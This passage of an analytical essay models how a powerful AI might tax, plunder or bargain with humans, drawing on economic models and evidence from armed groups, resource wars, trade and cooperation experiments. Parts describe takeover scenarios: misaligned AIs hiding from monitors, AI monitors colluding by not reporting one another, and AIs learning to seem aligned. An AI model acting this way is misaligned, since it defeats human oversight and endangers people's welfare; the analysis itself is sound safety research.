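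Suppose instead that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and each controls its own area. If the AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's area, and the AI gets less from then on. So it may do better to take a smaller amount every year, which Thompson calls skimming. This protects people only if they can move their production, which they can't do with a mine or a farm, and only if some rival would take less.

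People may also have no other AI to deal with, because there is only one such AI or because several have agreed not to compete. Even then, the AI has a reason not to take everything, since people left with nothing have little reason to produce more. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about human rulers in 1993. A bandit who is passing through takes everything, while one who plans to stay can gain more by taxing people lightly enough that they keep working.

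Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything once, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it could collect every year as a tax. If δ is its discount factor, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by taxing if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose seizing gives the AI 100 at once (S) and 5 in each later period (s), while taxing gives it 20 every period, starting now (T). Taxing is then worth at least as much as seizing if the AI's discount factor is about 0.84 or higher. At 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and seizing 145. At 0.8, taxing is worth 100 and seizing 120. The same condition applies to skimming, where s is what the AI still gets after people have moved.

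Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because backups could keep it running indefinitely. He warns that designers who deliberately make AIs short-sighted may encourage plunder. In Saklakov's formula, by contrast, an AI that cares little about the future has less reason to take over. Both could be right, because short sight could make an AI less likely to seek control but more destructive if it already had control.

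A ruling AI might gain by limiting its own power. If people produce 50 units when they fear losing everything and 100 when they trust a fixed tax rate, the AI gets 25 by taking a quarter of the larger amount, but only 20 by taking 40 percent of the smaller one. This works only if people believe the AI will keep to the rate, and it is hard to believe a promise from an AI that nobody can punish.

### How armed groups in Congo treated the people they taxed

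Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have behaved much as Olson's argument predicts. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) studied 650 places there, using records from 1995 onward. In 2000, the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Coltan is bulky and hard to hide, so armed groups settled at the mines, protected them and taxed their output. Miners could hide gold, so when its price rose later in the decade, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their money, and collected taxes there.

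Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied what happened when a rebel group lost the chance to tax. In 2009 the Congolese army drove FDLR rebels out of villages they had been taxing but couldn't stop them from hiding in the nearby forest. The rebels began raiding the same villages. The yearly chance of a kidnapping in a targeted village rose by 24 percentage points, of plunder by 10 and of rape by 18, and the increase in attacks lasted four to five years. The rebels avoided villages with soldiers and used informants to find out where the wealth was, which suggests they wanted loot rather than revenge.

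This supports the patience condition, but it also makes an AI's long life a poor guide to how it would rule. The rebels plundered because they no longer expected to collect taxes, not because they had become less patient by nature. In the example above, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would also plunder if it had more than about a 15 percent chance each year of losing its hold over people. If humans or rival AIs tried to prevent plunder by weakening the AI's control, they could provoke it unless they ended that control entirely.

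Henn and colleagues found that a 2004 peace agreement offering concessions to other rebels brought no such rise in violence but encouraged new armed groups to form. People who made concessions to one dangerous AI might likewise encourage others to make threats.

The Congolese evidence also suggests that a stable ruler isn't enough to make people better off. Sánchez de la Sierra found that households did better under a settled armed group if it was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, but not if it came from outside. A selfish AI with no ties to the people it taxed would be more like the outsiders.

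### When people's land is worth more than their taxes

Thompson assumes that after seizing everything, the AI gets less each year than it could get from taxes. That makes sense if the AI can take only human output, but it could also take people's land and energy and use them itself. Suppose these would bring it 25 a year. Seizing everything then brings 100 at once and 25 in every later year, while taxing brings only 20 a year, so the AI does better by seizing everything, however patient it is.

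| What the AI gets in each year after seizing everything | Lowest discount factor at which it would rather tax |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | None |

A more patient AI can even be worse for people. Suppose clearing away farms and cities gave the AI a net loss of 80 in the first year and a gain of 25 from the land every year after that. An AI with a discount factor below about 0.95 would keep collecting its 20 a year in taxes, because the gains from clearing the land come too late, while a more patient AI would clear it.

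Thompson uses comparative advantage to argue that human output has value, but as with wages, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's work is worth more than the resources that keep them alive.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. But if their land is worth more to the AI than their taxes, the outcome doesn't require impatience. Being able to leave may not help much either, since an AI that wants the land would benefit from their departure, and a rival AI might have no more use for them.

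### Making the AI pay in advance

An AI might have only one chance to take from people, perhaps because several others claim the same zinc, and so have no future taxes to protect. Thompson suggests people could respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offering to produce more if the AI pays first. Suppose the extra zinc is worth 10 to the AI when it arrives, and leaving people alone is worth 8. The AI pays in advance if it values the next period at least 80 percent as much as the present one. People keep their side of the bargain because the AI would take what little they have if they didn't.

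The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the second half of the 19th century. Caravans of perhaps 70 or 80 people came inland from the coast to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns, and most villages had no defenses. Leeson argues that villagers used credit to make trade more profitable for the caravans than plunder, and charged the caravans tribute to cover the risk of dealing with them. The evidence is reports by about 20 European travelers, which show that such trade took place but can't establish how often it prevented an attack.

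The villagers could hold back rubber, but this didn't protect them from capture. Leeson notes that caravans still profited from slaves, and one traveler described caravan members looting the countryside for food and captives. Land is just as hard to withhold. If people leave zinc in the ground to keep an AI from stealing it, the AI can still take the mine.

An AI might also harm people without wanting anything from them, for example by polluting their air. Thompson argues that people could pay it to pollute less, and that the worse the damage was, the more reason they would have to pay. But people who had nothing the AI could use would be unable to pay, however badly it was hurting them.

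### How a peaceful deal can leave people worse off than before AI

In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources. To be fully productive, it must leave people at least a share x̄, which sustains human work, institutions and infrastructure. If it leaves them less, its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

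People need a share x_h of resources to be as well off as before AI. If AI lets them produce three times as much from each unit, x_h is a third of the total.

An AI that doesn't care about people can keep everything and produce κθ, or leave them a large enough share x and produce κ(1 − x). It gains from leaving them a share only if x is less than 1 − θ, and people are better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h. A deal that improves on both sides' situation without the other is therefore possible only if

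θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Suppose x̄ is 0.05 and x_h is one third. If θ is 0.5, the AI gains by leaving people any share between 0.05 and a half, so both sides gain from a share between a third and a half. If θ is 0.8, the AI won't leave them more than a fifth, which is too little to restore their old standard of living. Capability doesn't appear in the condition because it equally multiplies what the AI can produce alone and what it can produce with people. Greater capability hurts people here only if it also makes the AI more independent.

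Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. What they would have without a deal, their disagreement point, can be far below their pre-AI welfare because the AI could fight them or outbid them for land and energy. An AI with all the bargaining power will offer them only enough to make them accept or to keep them working, whichever is more. If people would have half their pre-AI welfare without a deal, they get half. If they would have only 5 percent, the AI leaves them x̄, the share needed to keep them working, which in this example gives them about 22 percent of their pre-AI welfare. People can get such a poor deal even if the AI depends on them completely.

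Thompson's tax has much the same effect, since it leaves people enough to keep producing but doesn't guarantee that they live as well as before. Thompson considers this an escape from catastrophe, but by Mohseni's standard people have already lost.

Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that made both sides better off was possible without any alignment in 62 percent of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37 percent. The difference comes from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and aren't forecasts. In a separate illustration, the AI's bargaining power and independence both grow over time, and people become worse off than they were before AI when the AI could maintain only about a third of its output without them.

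### Where human leverage comes from

People have leverage if they can withhold something the AI needs or harm it. Mohseni measures the loss from each as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if the two fractions add up to more than x_h. Suppose x_h is one third, and the AI would lose a tenth of its output without people's help. If people can also destroy 30 percent of its output, their leverage is 0.4, which is enough. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive and people can destroy no more than before, the damage is only 3 percent of its output and their leverage falls to 0.13.

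Relations between the United States and Native American tribes show how the terms can change when fighting gets easier for the stronger side. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports findings by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney. Treaties with the tribes far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties. At first, settlers who wanted tribal land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. After the country set up a standing army in the 1840s, soldiers could fight for them. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) likewise describes how the government at first mostly bought land from the tribes and later took it by force.

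The army may not be the whole explanation, since the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade* has the peaceful period lasting only until about 1830. But the case still differs from Congo, where the rebels wanted income from villagers' work. The settlers wanted the land itself, so the tribes couldn't protect themselves by threatening to stop producing.

Competition among AIs would lead them to offer people more for their help, but no more than that help is worth. If an AI could maintain 95 percent of its output without people, competing AIs wouldn't offer people more than 5 percent of the resources.

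Competition among people would lower the price an AI has to pay. Suppose an AI would lose 100 without a machine part that either of two countries could make at a cost of 10. The countries would undercut each other until the price was close to 10. If they sold the part jointly, they could ask for almost 100. In Mohseni's terms, people have leverage only if they control a chokepoint, meaning something the AI needs and can't get from anyone else. Thompson's proposal to withhold production has the same problem, because it treats humanity as a single producer. Billions of people would find it hard to hold out together, and the AI could buy from whoever gave in first.

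Control of advanced chips is a likely chokepoint, but it might protect only the people who have it. Mohseni considers a case where 5 percent of the population controls what the AI needs. Even without alignment, this group stays above the pre-AI baseline until the AI can maintain 92 percent of its output without people. Everyone else needs a highly aligned AI to stay above that baseline once it can maintain just half its output alone. The difference arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If everyone had the small group's advantages, nobody would need an aligned AI at the halfway point. Most people's living standards would therefore depend on whether the small group bargained for them too.

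### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, they can stay above the baseline only if it cares about them. Its alignment, α, is the weight it puts on human welfare rather than on its own goal. By leaving people the share x_h, it gives up κx_h of its own output and raises human welfare from zero to the pre-AI baseline, b_H, which is 0.632 in the model. It will do this only if αb_H is more than (1 − α)κx_h, so its alignment has to be at least

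κx_h/(κx_h + b_H).

If people need a tenth of the resources, this minimum is 0.94 at κ = 100 and 0.99 at κ = 1,000. As long as people need a fixed share, an AI that keeps getting more capable has to be almost perfectly aligned to leave them that share.

Growth could prevent this. If technology reduced the share people need in step with the AI's capability, so that x_h was always 1/κ, the minimum would stay at about 0.61. The discussion of insatiable goals also raised the question of whether that share can shrink fast enough, and the answer makes a large difference. In Mohseni's calculations, when the AI has a strong position in every respect, the median alignment required is 0.98 if the value of its goal grows with its capability and 0.51 if it doesn't.

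The numbers depend on the units. If human welfare is measured from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the required alignment falls from 0.94 to 0.14, although the AI behaves the same way. Nobody could therefore declare a real system safe because it scored 0.95. But whatever the units, if the AI's gain from each unit of resources keeps growing relative to people's gain, the required alignment approaches 1.

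This seems hard to reconcile with Paul Christiano's view that even slight concern might lead an AI to spare humanity. Part of the difference is that keeping people alive takes fewer resources than keeping them as well off as before. Christiano also takes slight concern to mean that an AI spends a tiny fraction of its income on people, whereas an AI in Mohseni's model gives each unit of resources to whichever use it values more. If κ is 1,000 and AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, an AI with an alignment of 0.9 would choose to give people nothing. Which picture fits future systems better depends on how training shapes their goals.

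An AI might also care about the wrong thing. Developers may train it on something they can measure, such as people's reported satisfaction, which only partly tracks their welfare. If an AI has an alignment of 0.9, but only half its concern is for people's welfare and the other half is for something that doesn't depend on what they get, it bargains like an AI with an alignment of 0.82.

Barnett argues that satisfying people would take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would have little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if people care only about consumption. But if they also want to be able to correct the AI, it has to care enough to let them, even if its goals are limited. The more likely people are to use that power, the more the AI has to care, because each correction could stop it from achieving its goals.

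### Why partial alignment could make a halt more likely

People who expect worse terms later may halt AI development even if both sides could have gained by continuing. In an example that Mohseni calculates, more alignment at first makes such wasteful halts more common.

| Alignment of the AI | Share of cases in which people halt although both sides could gain by continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
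| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

The cases differ in how independent the AI becomes and how much bargaining power it gains. While the AI is still weak, an alignment of 0.8 is enough for it to leave people all the resources, so they have a great deal to lose when it becomes stronger and that alignment is no longer enough. An unaligned AI offers worse terms early on, so people have less to lose when it becomes stronger.

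The exact figures come from one example, but the problem could easily arise in practice. People who realize that an AI's generosity might not last could halt a fairly well-aligned one, while people who don't realize this might continue with one that would later leave them poor.

### How less generous AIs could crowd out generous ones

Companies copy and modify AI systems all the time, so aligning one system doesn't determine how people will fare. An AI that leaves resources to people has less to invest in its own growth. Suppose aligned AIs give people 10 percent of what they hold each year and misaligned AIs give them nothing. If every AI then doubles what it keeps, a misaligned group that starts with 1 percent of all AI-held resources will have half of them after about 44 years.

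Penalties can keep misaligned AIs from spreading. In Mohseni's model, they spread only if their expected penalty is smaller than the share of resources that aligned AIs give away. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of each one's resources, the expected loss is 25 percent, so aligned AIs do better. If misaligned AIs learn to hide and monitors catch only 15 percent, the expected loss falls to 7.5 percent, and the misaligned ones spread. More generous AIs need stronger protection because they give up more.

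Using AIs as monitors adds another danger, since misaligned monitors may not report one another. With the original figures, aligned AIs win as long as misaligned ones hold less than 60 percent of the resources. Above that share, there are too few honest monitors, and the misaligned AIs take over. If aligned AIs left people 20 percent instead of 10, the tipping point would fall from 60 percent to 20. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group of AIs they watch.

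AIs that all care about people somewhat could still fail to support them. Each would prefer that another AI supported people, so the most caring AIs do so first and grow more slowly than the rest. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources is less aligned than a single AI would need to be, the human share eventually drops to x_h or below, even if another AI is very well aligned and generous.

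The proof relies on each AI deciding what to give one period at a time. An AI that planned ahead might reinvest everything now and give more later, or spend resources making other AIs give their share. The assumption that AIs grow in proportion to what they keep also describes the present poorly, because companies and customers now decide which systems to copy. Mohseni counts it as a penalty when a developer retires a misaligned system or customers abandon it. Such penalties could be strong while people make these decisions, but they would weaken if AIs began to choose their own successors or learned to seem aligned.

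### Whether people could be safe without leverage

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, which gave the cell control over its mitochondria. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job. Domesticated animals also survive on their owners' terms, as the decline of horses showed.

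These cases suggest that a partner nobody needs is in danger. They are weaker evidence of what people could achieve, because neither bacteria nor horses had any say in what their partners wanted. People are still building AI systems and can try to shape the goals of those systems.

An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would be as well off as before if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. The danger therefore depends on whether the AI wants the resources that people use, and even an AI that planned to leave for space might want those resources at first.

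Mohseni argues that someone has to enforce the law once people have lost their leverage, in answer to the many people who would rather rely on law than on an AI's good intentions. If AI remains a tool, everyone else depends on the people who control it. If an AI enforces the law, its own alignment matters, and building an AI so that it can't break the law is itself a kind of alignment.

The problem may still be easier to solve once it has moved to the enforcer. Human legal systems work even though most judges and police officers care little about any particular citizen, partly because officials watch one another and powerful people want the law to protect their own property. AIs that owned property might uphold the law to protect it, as Robin Hanson hopes. But they could protect one another's property and not people's, much as the United States protected settlers' farms while its army took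 land from Native American tribes. People would be safer if AIs couldn't take human property without putting their own at risk, for example because humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies.

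## What human wars show about wealth, trade and resources

Nobody has fought a war with an AI, so the closest evidence on whether abundance brings peace comes from wars between people. Economists have studied how violence changes when a region suddenly becomes richer or poorer, and political scientists have studied whether countries that trade with each other fight less.

### Why wealth can both prevent and cause fighting

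People with good jobs have more to lose by fighting. A farmhand who joins a rebel group, for example, gives up farm wages. Economists call this the opportunity-cost effect. But a richer region also offers more to steal, which is the prize effect.

Dube and Vargas (2008), in an early draft of *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, use a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó that combines the two effects. Workers either produce goods or join armed groups that steal a share of everyone's income. Each extra fighter adds less to the loot than the one before, and people switch sides until fighting and working pay equally well. Let w be the wage, R the total income from capital, L the number of workers and F the number who fight. If the fighters steal a share S(F) of all income, the two activities pay the same when

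S(F)/F × (R/w + L) = 1.

The number of fighters therefore depends on how large capital income is relative to the wage. For example, suppose there are 100 workers, and fighters steal a share equal to 2 percent times the square root of their number, so 25 fighters steal 10 percent.

| Situation | Fighters out of 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Capital earns as much as 150 wages | 25 |
| Wages double | 12 |
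| Income from capital doubles | 64 |
| Both double | 25 |

In this model, growth reduces fighting only if it raises wages faster than income from capital. If both grow at the same rate, just as many people fight as before. A higher price for goods that take many workers to produce should therefore reduce violence, and a higher price for goods produced mostly by machines should increase it.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

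Researchers could test this in Colombia's civil war, which involved left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. Growing coffee employs far more people than producing oil. Dube and Vargas (2013) tracked attacks, clashes and deaths in more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When world prices moved, they compared the change in violence in places that produced a lot of coffee or oil with the change elsewhere. Changes in supply in other countries caused the price movements, so Colombian violence is unlikely to have caused them.

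Coffee prices fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas estimate that the fall led to 18 percent more guerrilla attacks, 31 percent more paramilitary attacks, 22 percent more clashes and 14 percent more deaths in the average coffee municipality, compared with places that grew no coffee. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas, which would have made it easier for armed groups to recruit. Paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage, and guerrillas gave their members food and clothing.

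Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, which led to 14 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average oil municipality. Local governments there received more revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians and other leaders. In one case that Dube and Vargas describe, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets. Thieves also drilled many holes in the country's main pipeline.

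Satellite images showed no larger increase in coca planting in coffee areas than elsewhere. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the violence there, that farmers replaced coffee with coca, the raw material for cocaine. The size of the coffee effect is less certain than its direction, because in the 2008 draft the same fall in prices raised the four measures of violence by only 4 to 8 percent.

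### Whether the pattern holds in other countries

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, screened 3,346 records and found 46 studies that used price changes that local violence was unlikely to have caused. They could put the results of 37 on a common scale, where −0.021 means that when prices rise by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they typically vary), conflict falls by 0.021 of its own standard deviation.

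| What became more expensive | Average effect in these studies | Estimate that allows the effect to differ by place |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | −0.021 | −0.009 (could be chance) |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals that people dig by hand | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 0.000 | +0.003 (could be chance) |
| All types, weighted equally | −0.001 (could be chance) | +0.004 (could be chance) |

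Prices can change enough to make these seemingly tiny effects large. Blair and colleagues calculate that a 190 percent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 percent.

Estimates that allow the effect to differ by place are the better guide to a new situation. They provide stronger evidence that oil wealth causes conflict than that high farm prices prevent it. Farm prices may have a less consistent effect because some crops need few workers. Higher banana prices, for example, made conflict worse only where bananas grew on large plantations.

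Diamonds and gold that people dig by hand provide a lot of work, but they are also easy to carry off, and higher prices for them slightly increase conflict. Higher prices have no clear effect on conflict where the mines are commercial, although only four estimates support this result. Rebels may leave commercial mines alone because running one takes engineers and heavy equipment.

Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, found that a rise in farm prices of one standard deviation made a civil war about 30 percent less likely to start. Full-scale civil wars had long seemed to be an exception to the pattern for farm products, because a 2014 study by Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that price changes had no effect on whether new conflicts began. Ciccone reanalyzed their data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, using fixed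 weights for each price. Bazzi and Blattman had weighted prices by a country's recent exports. A country sliding toward war may export less, so their measure could mix price changes with early effects of the unrest.

Ciccone cites a study of 132 countries in which higher oil prices worsened conflict where the oil was on land but reduced it where the oil was offshore. Rebels can't easily reach an offshore platform, while the government can still spend the revenue on soldiers or public services.

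### When scarcity makes war between countries more attractive

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models a country that buys a limited resource, such as oil, from another country. Each year the buyer can either keep paying or arm itself and invade. An invasion destroys part of the remaining oil, but the buyer captures the rest and no longer has to pay for it.

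Whether scarcity makes invasion more attractive depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose the yearly supply of oil halves. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price has to quadruple before buyers halve their purchases. Total spending then doubles, so buyers have more to gain by invading. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises by only 41 percent and total spending falls by 29 percent, so they have less to gain.

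Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for oil range from 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run and remain below 1 in the long run. When elasticity is below 1, the buyer in the model has a growing incentive to invade as the oil runs down, and war is certain if the buyer can capture a large enough share of the oil.

Competition among sellers can make a war over resources start sooner. An oil company that expects an invasion next year will sell all it can now, because it would lose whatever it left in the ground. Each company ignores its effect on the others, but together they make oil scarce sooner, which gives the buying country reason to invade sooner. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace".

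A government that controls production of a resource can sometimes prevent a war over it by selling more slowly. But the buyer then has to stay armed to get good terms, and the seller indirectly pays for those weapons. If the weapons are expensive enough, government control can cause a war that free trade would have avoided.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the model to the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 over deposits of guano and nitrates. British farmers kept buying both for fertilizer even at high prices. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the revenue and in 1872 to regulate the industry together, but joint control failed. Victory increased Chile's treasury by 900 percent. The case illustrates the model but can't show how often scarcity leads to war.

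*The geography of interstate resource wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) tests whether the location of oilfields affects conflict between countries. A country can seize a field just across the border without conquering much else, so the paper's theory predicts more conflict when oil lies close to the border. It also predicts more conflict when one country's oil is much closer to the border than the other's, because when both have oil there, each has something to lose. Data on the distances between oilfields and borders support the theory for conflicts since the Second World War.

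### Whether trade keeps countries at peace

War usually interrupts trade, so countries that trade with each other have a reason to avoid it. But countries that expect to stay at peace also trade more, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and addressed this partly by looking for influences on trade that had no separate effect on war. They found that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade more with each other, but more likely to fight if they trade more with everyone else, because each then depends less on the other. The effects were especially large for countries close to each other.

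Suppose a country sells 20 units of goods to its neighbor and has no other customers. If the two went to war, it would lose all 20 sales. If it could sell 15 of those units elsewhere, it would lose only 5.

Other researchers disagree about whether trade with the rest of the world reduces conflict. A Cato Institute research brief points to evidence that it does, perhaps because other countries prefer to do business with peaceful partners. But countries sometimes keep trading with their enemies during a war, according to *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, and the more two economies depend on each other, the more reason they have to do so. If trade would continue anyway, the fear of losing it can't do much to prevent a war.

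In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer also question the idea that potential losses deter war. If a country fears losing its trade, its rival can use that fear to demand more. They argue that economic ties instead help prevent war by letting governments show how strongly they feel without using force. For example, a government that imposes sanctions at real cost to its own economy is probably not bluffing.

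The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that dependence can even cause a war if a country expects to lose access to something it needs. A reviewer in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable found the argument sensible but had concerns about the book's theory and research design.

The First World War is the best-known counterexample to the idea that trade brings peace, because Europe's economies were closely linked when it began. Gartzke and Lupu (2012) reply in *Trading on Preconceptions* that the war started in Eastern Europe, where countries depended on each other much less. In the decades before 1914, the closely linked powers generally settled their crises without bloodshed, while crises in the east regularly turned violent. Alliances then drew the western powers into the war that began there.

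The historian William Mulligan sees economic ties as less benign in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*. *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review of the book in Engelsberg Ideas, concludes that trade and finance can also cause tension. Both accounts could be right, since economic ties may have created disputes that the closely linked powers still had good reason to settle.

### What this suggests about AI

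Wealth from AI would resemble oil more than coffee, because it would come mainly from machines and go mainly to their owners. The Colombian results therefore suggest that the prize effect would outweigh the opportunity-cost effect. None of these studies involved AI, so this is an inference, but the Dal Bós' model supports it. In the example with 100 workers, halving wages raises the number of fighters from 25 to 64, just as doubling the income from capital does. Full automation could both lower wages and raise income from capital.

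This points most directly to conflict between people who own AI and people who have little left to lose. Sharing the income from AI would make fighting less attractive if people who took part lost their payments. Payments they kept either way would not give them the same reason to stay peaceful.

If AI systems did the fighting themselves, they would give up whatever they could have produced instead. For very productive machines that would be a large loss, which favors peace. But if owners kept adding digital workers until each one barely covered its running costs, they would give up little by moving a few more of them into an army, while the land and energy they could capture might be worth more than ever.

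An attacker also has to be able to use what it captures. People who seized a data center might be unable to run it, much as rebels can't run a commercial mine. An AI that seized a solar farm could probably use the electricity at once. Wealth in space might be like offshore oil, too far away for most attackers to reach.

Abundance might affect people and some AIs in opposite ways. People will give up almost anything for enough food and heat, so a shortage gives them more reason to fight and plenty gives them less. But by the logic of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, an AI whose success rises in direct proportion to its resources would have more reason to fight over a larger supply. An AI that valued resources logarithmically would have neither more nor less reason to fight, because the total value it placed on the supply would stay the same as the supply grew.

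The results on trade suggest that trading with AIs would protect people only while the AIs couldn't get the same things elsewhere. As AIs traded more with one another, each would lose less by breaking with humans. If Gartzke and Lupu are right about 1914, people could have close ties with most AIs and still be drawn into a war by one that needed nothing from humans.

### Where the comparison with human wars breaks down

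Soldiers on both sides in a human war need food and fear death, and neither side is vastly more intelligent than the other. Machines don't eat wheat or drink from wells, so they would have no direct use for some of the things people fight over. But an AI that could restore its fighters from backups might risk them more readily than any human army would.

Countries also seldom gain when a rival's population disappears, because conquered people can work and pay taxes. Colombia's armed groups needed someone to keep producing oil, or they would have had nothing to steal. Settlers who wanted land for themselves are the exception, and an AI that could use land without human workers would be like them. Evidence from wars in which the winner wanted living subjects therefore probably understates the danger from such an AI.

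Most of the evidence on prices comes from poor countries and measures how violence changed within a few years of a price change, so it can't show what would happen in an economy 100 times as large. Dube and Vargas summarize studies that compare whole countries, which find that economic growth lowers the risk of civil war and that exporting oil raises it. An economy run by AI might both grow quickly and resemble an oil exporter, so these two findings suggest opposite effects on its risk of conflict.

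## Whether more capable agents share resources better in experiments

If greater intelligence reduces conflict, smarter people and more capable AI systems should do better in games where everyone gains from restraint. Researchers can test this in the laboratory by sorting players by ability, fixing the rules and counting how often the players cooperate. These games only approximate real conflict, but nobody can rerun a war with more intelligent leaders to see whether they would avoid it.

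### Intelligence and cooperation in people

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) reports a series of games played by 792 students. In one version, students took a test of abstract reasoning and came back two days later to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 45 minutes. The researchers had high scorers and low scorers play in separate groups, without telling them why. In each round, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, the betrayer got 50 and the victim 12. After each round, the pair had a 75 percent chance of playing together again. Otherwise, they moved on to new partners.

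Groups of high scorers and groups of low scorers cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 percent among high scorers but stayed at about 40 percent among low scorers. Mixed groups cooperated more than groups of low scorers and about as much as groups of high scorers.

Much of the gap came from consistency. Low scorers were more likely to betray a partner right after both had cooperated, which gained them 2 points at once but lost them more later. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. High scorers were at least as likely as low scorers to answer betrayal with betrayal, so they weren't simply kinder.

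Other studies also link intelligence to cooperation. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more for every 100 points on their school's average score on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Schools differ in more than their students' intelligence, so this is weaker evidence than experiments that sort individuals by intelligence. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel found that a pair's average IQ helps predict whether both players cooperate, and that high-IQ players are more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

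### Why the gain depends on repetition

In a single round of the students' game, a player earns 2 more points by betraying than by cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 13 more if the partner betrays. How much repetition can offset this advantage depends on how likely another round is.

Suppose each player either always betrays or cooperates until the other betrays. With a 75 percent chance of another round, two cooperators earn 192 points each on average, while someone who betrays a cooperator earns 125. A player then does better by cooperating if the partner is more than 16 percent likely to cooperate too. With a 50 percent chance of another round, that threshold rises to 38 percent. If there is no next round, cooperating earns less than betraying, however likely the partner is to cooperate.

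Proto and colleagues also ran the game with a 50 percent chance of another round. In all but one session, high scorers cooperated about as little as low scorers. In a game with only one round, intelligence can even reduce cooperation, according to *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*.

These results are better evidence that AI would trade peacefully than that it wouldn't attack. Someone who cheats in a trade has to deal with the victim again, but in Salib and Goldstein's game a successful attack permanently disables the other side. A more intelligent player would be better at seeing that nobody would be left to retaliate.

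Intelligence made little difference in an assurance game, the kind of game that abundance might create by removing the motive to attack a peaceful opponent. Players got 48 points each if both cooperated. A player who didn't cooperate got 25 whatever the partner did, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. But a student who trusted the wrong partner only missed out on 25 points and could keep playing, whereas people might not get another chance after trusting the wrong AI.

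Players may also cooperate less when they know how intelligent their partners are. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that giving players this information lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less able. If AI systems behaved similarly, an AI that knew it was far more capable than people might trust them less than it trusted other AIs.

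### What recent AI models do with a shared pool

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 similar games with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute up to 4 per round to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up with fewer than 120 units, a disaster may destroy everything the players have kept.

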